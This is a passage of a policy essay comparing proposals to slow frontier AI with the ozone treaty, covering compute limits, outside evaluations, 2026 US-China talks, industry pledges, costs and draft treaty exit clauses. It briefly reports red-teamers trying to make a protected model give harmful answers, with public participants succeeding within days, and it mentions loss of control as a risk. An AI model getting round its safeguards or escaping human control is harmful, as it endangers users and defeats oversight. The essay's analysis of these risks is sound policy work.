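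Some campaigners reply that AI has an equally plain remedy: stop building more capable systems. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2023 an open letter made a milder proposal, asking laboratories to pause for six months, and Hinton called it "utterly unrealistic". His remark was therefore partly about what people would accept, and they have not readily accepted "stop burning carbon" either.

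A country that closes a coal plant can get the same electricity from wind turbines, but a country that stopped building AI would have to do without whatever the next systems could do. The ozone negotiators also lacked replacements for most uses of CFCs when they signed, but they knew that fewer CFCs meant less chlorine in the stratosphere, and no proposed measure for AI reduces the danger as directly.

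### Limits on training

Most proposals for slowing AI would limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and it is easier to regulate than ideas or data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, quotes a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find a large data centre, suppliers can refuse to sell it chips, and its owner can count the operations.

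The highest limit in the treaty proposals they collected is 10,000 times the lowest. The lowest comes from a treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023, and the highest from the campaign group PauseAI. The last column compares each limit with the compute that OpenAI's older models needed, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI.

| Proposal or rule | Limit (FLOP) | Rough comparison |
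|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | GPT-2 (2019) |
| Tolga Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | A third of GPT-3 (2020) |
| Robert Trager and colleagues' certification scheme | 10²⁴ | Three times GPT-3 |
| PauseAI, and the European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | Half of GPT-4 (2023) |
| President Biden's order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Five times GPT-4 |

Under the treaty proposals, a developer above the limit would face outside checks, while the EU act and the American order added only safety duties or reporting requirements. Some proposals also set a second, higher limit. Miotti and Wasil would let only an international consortium train models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Bilge would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By comparison, the opening positions on CFCs in 1986 ranged from a freeze to a 95 per cent cut, a twentyfold difference in what countries could still use.

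Any fixed limit also becomes less strict over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a developer at the limit could train a model as good as one that would take about 180 times as much compute today. A limit might slow this progress, since researchers need compute for their experiments, but nobody knows by how much. Miotti and Wasil therefore propose that governments review the limit at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. The ozone treaty requires a review only every four years.

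### Tests by outsiders

Outside evaluation interferes less with development, because a company whose model passes can carry on. But it is hard to know what a pass means. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every way a system might do harm. The British government's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

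Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do something dangerous in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous, as with the written tests of biological knowledge. Righetti would therefore design tests, such as uplift studies with novices, whose results would persuade policymakers to stop a project. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that a system is safe. The choice matters most while evidence is missing, because development would continue under Righetti's rule but stop under theirs.

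*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which outsiders with strong incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions. None succeeded on all ten. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Outside testing found the weakness, which is a good reason to do more of it, but passing the private test was poor evidence of how the system would perform in public use.

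### Whether AI has a substitute

A substitute for dangerous AI would have to do the same job without the danger, and training on human feedback is one partial example. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The training also made the model somewhat less likely to produce abusive text. Other companies adopted the method without any law requiring it, much as aerosol makers had switched to propane, because the safer product was also better. But the method teaches a system to give answers that people like, which doesn't guarantee that a more capable system would stay under control.

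Two more ambitious candidates address loss of control. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio proposed building a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. It might do much of what researchers want, but many customers now pay for agents, and without agency they would lose much of the product. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have suggested extracting the algorithms that a model has learned and proving mathematically that they meet safety requirements. Finke notes that many developers treat such proofs as out of reach.

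Even a good substitute would be hard to recognise. HFC-134a contains no chlorine, so chemists knew before testing it that it would not destroy ozone as CFCs do. AI systems have no comparable property that an inspector could look for.

Firms developed most of the cheap CFC substitutes only after governments had promised to cut CFCs, which gives some reason for hope. A limit on AI training might likewise direct money towards safety, especially if developers knew that governments would raise the limit once certain conditions were met. Finke warns that companies would work to meet those conditions whether or not doing so made AI safer. Voluntary promises have been a weak incentive. In 2023 OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team researching how to control much more capable systems, but *Fortune* reported the following year that the team never received it.

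### Two countries and one supply chain

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's known large AI computing clusters and China 15 per cent. These shares are rough because many clusters are missing from the data, but the two countries clearly hold most of the world's capacity. By comparison, they produce about 45 per cent of fossil CO2 emissions. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. An effective treaty on frontier AI might therefore need fewer than ten governments, though the United States and China are rivals.

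Rivalry changes the calculation for the two leading countries. Suppose, as before, that a powerful system is worth 4 units to the country that builds it and carries a separate 5 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which every country loses 100 units. Suppose also that a country loses 2 units if it waits while its rival builds. The table shows a country's expected gain or loss.

| | The rival waits | The rival builds |
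|---|---|---|
| **The country waits** | 0 | −7 |
| **The country builds** | −1 | −5.75 |

The country does better to wait if its rival waits and to build if its rival builds. This is a coordination game, like the chip game with a known threshold. Waiting is better as long as the country thinks its rival is more than about 56 per cent likely to wait too. A treaty would mainly have to give each side that confidence, for instance by letting inspectors count chips.

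The result changes if being ahead is valuable in itself. If a country that builds alone also gains 2 units from its lead, its payoff rises from −1 to +1, and building is better whatever the rival does. Both would still prefer that neither built, but now each is tempted to cheat, so the treaty needs penalties as well as inspections.

American officials talk as if their country's lead over China in AI were very valuable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

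### Washington and Beijing since September

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents.

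*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese government texts, which differ little. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese government called it AI and said "in November". Both said the purpose was to exchange views on "risks and benefits", and neither mentioned limits on what companies may build.

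The channel is the more practical of the two measures. If AI agents broke into Chinese power stations, American officials would want to assure Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also isn't public who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The July break-ins suggest another limit. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, American officials might have honestly denied responsibility during the week OpenAI took to trace the attack.

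Chinese commentators wanted the November talks to go further. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the two sides define a serious risk and a severe loss of control, and set rules on which incidents governments must report, how fast, and what happens if they don't. These rules would create duties for governments, but they are one side's wishes for the agenda.

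Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

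The next day Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. This is compatible with his rejection of global rules, since the deal would be between two countries. But it would leave out the other countries that would belong to a wider treaty.

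On the same day, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A government could keep the narrow version while letting software choose targets in a smaller operation. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

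The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The governments set the second AI dialogue for 27 November, and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made talks easier for him. But Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

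### Endorsements and obligations

Some of the people building AI have asked for a slowdown more openly than governments have. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, it proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted that "Dario is right". ANI reported no similar commitment on pace. American competition law also makes it risky for rival companies to agree among themselves to slow down, which is one reason they want governments involved.

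Amodei wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research centre GovAI, examines this limit in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up. Qian concludes that how much lead feels sufficient depends more on fear of losing the race than on any measurement, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason not to slow down.

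Chip restrictions add to the difficulty. Amodei's plan relies on them to lengthen the lead, but China regards them as hostile, and his third step requires China's cooperation.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on super intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit, it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

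| Step in 2026 | Who backed it | What anyone must do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement on pacing AI | About 1,300 staff of AI companies | Nothing; the signatories asked for government help |
| Amodei's essay | Amodei, with public support from Altman and Musk | Nothing by law; two companies promised to admit evaluators |
| September agreement | The American and Chinese governments | Talk again, and set up a channel |
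| White House accord | Trump and six companies | Nothing by law; the companies promised controls and audits |
| Joint guardrails | Trump and Xi, by Trump's account | Nothing published |

By publishing what they find, the evaluators and auditors could still give governments information they would otherwise lack, as the technology panel's reviews did for the ozone treaty's members. But no company has agreed to a limit on training, and the likely penalty for a company that breaks its promises is embarrassment.

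### What a slowdown would forgo

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what slowing AI would cost, but reported revenues give some idea of the scale. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above 65 billion dollars at the end of July 2026. *The Business Times* put OpenAI's above 40 billion in August, and a later Axios report, based on unnamed sources, put it near 70 billion. Using the lower figures, if a slowdown held the two companies' combined annualised revenue at 105 billion dollars over a year in which it would otherwise have doubled, they would lose roughly 50 billion dollars. A limit on training new models would probably cost them less at first, since customers would keep buying existing ones.

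The investment is larger. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about 725 billion dollars in 2026, much of it on data centres. That money is at risk only if companies cannot use the data centres to run the models they already have.

The losses from a binding limit on AI would fall on firms that have little else to sell. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas AI models bring in nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Data centres supplied $89 billion of the $96.2 billion in revenue that *Fortune* reported for Nvidia's quarter to July. If the owners of threatened assets fight hardest, these companies have more reason to resist a binding limit than DuPont had. Some of their leaders say they want one anyway. They may be sincere, but a limit on every competitor would also protect the companies already ahead.

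The wider cost depends on how much everyone else would have gained from AI. If AI would have raised the world's economic growth by one percentage point a year, a year's delay would leave output about 1 per cent lower in every later year, a loss of more than a trillion dollars annually. If AI turns out to be as ordinary as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, both the loss and the danger would be much smaller. The more powerful people expect AI to become, the more dangerous and the more valuable it usually seems to them, whereas a person could believe both that CFCs were very dangerous and that giving them up would cost little.

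Governments would also weigh the strategic disadvantage of stopping. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. At the rates of progress the UN panel cites, the tasks that leading systems can complete become 2 to 3.5 times as long in seven months. The United States would lose its whole lead if it alone stopped for that long, but would keep it if China stopped at the same time and neither country cheated.

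### Who could be paid

Under the ozone treaty, rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs. That method fits AI badly, because the countries that would have to hold back are the United States and China, and no other country is rich enough to compensate them, so any payment would have to be between the two. The United States could offer chips, for example. But Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, while it builds its own industry. Chips may therefore be a weaker inducement than American officials once assumed.

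Most proposals to share the benefits of AI would help countries that have little AI, not compensate those that stop building it. António Guterres has proposed a UN fund of up to 3 billion dollars to help developing countries acquire skills and computing power. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for instance those above 1 per cent of world output. One per cent of world output is now more than a trillion dollars a year, about seventeen times Anthropic's total revenue, so no developer would owe anything today with that threshold.

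These ideas could still help bring smaller countries into a treaty. A country with no laboratories gives up little by accepting a limit, but it might host a data centre for a company that wants to escape one. A share of the benefits would give it a reason to refuse. Xi made a related point when he told the APEC summit that countries must keep the development of technology open, according to Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026). China gives much of its AI away as open models, which loses it some sales but earns it goodwill abroad. However, a developer cannot take back an open model that proves dangerous.

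Bilge proposes a joint laboratory, as do Miotti and Wasil. Such a laboratory would go further, since every member would share in what it built. Finke sees the attraction, because a single project would no longer have to race anybody. He also thinks it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that a successful laboratory could become more powerful than some of the states that created it.

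### Two draft treaties and their exits

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require close oversight of any model above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and how the company is run. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would cover misuse and malfunction, including loss of control, but not unemployment or inequality. Leaving those out is probably wise, since each added issue would bring in another group of objectors.

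Under this design, a company could resume after a pause once the institutes were satisfied, so development would depend on evaluations that Scholefield and colleagues themselves call an immature science. Unlike the IPCC, the institutes would have the power to stop a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments that oppose "globalist regulation" would object to this power. But a company that was sure of its model would be free to continue, which makes the treaty easier to accept than a general halt.

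Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have already signed a cap on training compute, and asks how it should end. He also assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Other researchers have suggested hardware for which the signatories hold one another's keys, so that any of them could call a halt. Finke rates several conditions under which the members might raise the cap.

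| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| A member's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and in society's defences | High | Medium | Medium |

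The condition that best reflects the risk requires experts to agree on how much progress is enough, and Finke expects that American and Chinese specialists would now give contradictory answers if surveyed. He therefore adapts the Vienna Convention on ozone, which put research before cuts, by reversing the order. The cap would apply at once, and a new organisation would spend five years working out the conditions for raising it. If the members could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

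This favors whichever member most wants to resume. It only has to reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, the cuts continue unless members agree to change them.

Finke would also let a member withdraw early on four months' notice, if it cited extraordinary events. The table compares this with earlier treaties.

| Treaty | When a member may give notice | Notice | Withdrawals |
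|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Four years after taking on its cuts | One year | None |
| Paris Agreement | Three years after the treaty took effect | One year | United States, twice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | At any time, citing extraordinary events | Six months | United States, 2002 |
| Finke's proposal | At any time, citing extraordinary events | Four months | – |

He chose four months because a country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up, and members would need time to respond. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Without one, a member usually has no right to leave under the general law of treaties unless the others consent or the treaty implies such a right.

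The short notice period for withdrawal protects members from outsiders better than from each other. A member could prepare its staff, data and methods while still inside the treaty, then give notice and start training four months later. The others would have time to resume their own work, which would reduce the advantage of leaving, but the race would start again.

### Wider than climate's gap, or narrower

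The best reason to think the remedy gap is wider for AI is that nobody can measure it. UNEP publishes the climate shortfall in tonnes each year, but nobody can say how much danger a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would remove, or whether a promise to admit auditors is a tenth or nine tenths of what is needed. Without such a figure, governments can't judge whether a proposed division of the effort is fair, or notice that a treaty is failing.

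Partial agreement may also achieve less on AI than on climate. If nine out of ten equal countries cut their CO2, the world gets nine tenths of the benefit. For AI, the benefit depends on where the risk comes from. If each of ten countries ran a separate 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 per cent, and it would fall to 5 per cent if nine of them abstained. But if the risk came from a flaw that all such systems shared, one country going ahead would expose everyone to nearly all of it.

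The United States and China also see AI as a source of power over each other, which is hardly true of coal. A treaty that left both better off could still fail because one gained less than the other.

The first argument that the gap is narrower is that little would have to change. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so cutting CO2 means replacing power stations, cars and steelworks that people use every day. A limit on training the next generation of AI would not shut down anything people use now. A few companies in two countries would give up gains they expect but don't yet have. People generally resist this less than losing something they own, though the companies' investors might not. A limit could also be temporary, whereas CO2 emissions have to stay low permanently.

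A government that feared losing control of its own AI systems would have a selfish reason to hold back, though rivalry with other governments could outweigh it. Governments seldom have such a reason to cut CO2 emissions.

An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, would avoid the dispute over exempting China that kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. Chinese commentators are now asking for reporting duties that would bind both countries, and no negotiating rule exempts either one. A formal treaty would still need the approval of two thirds of the US Senate.
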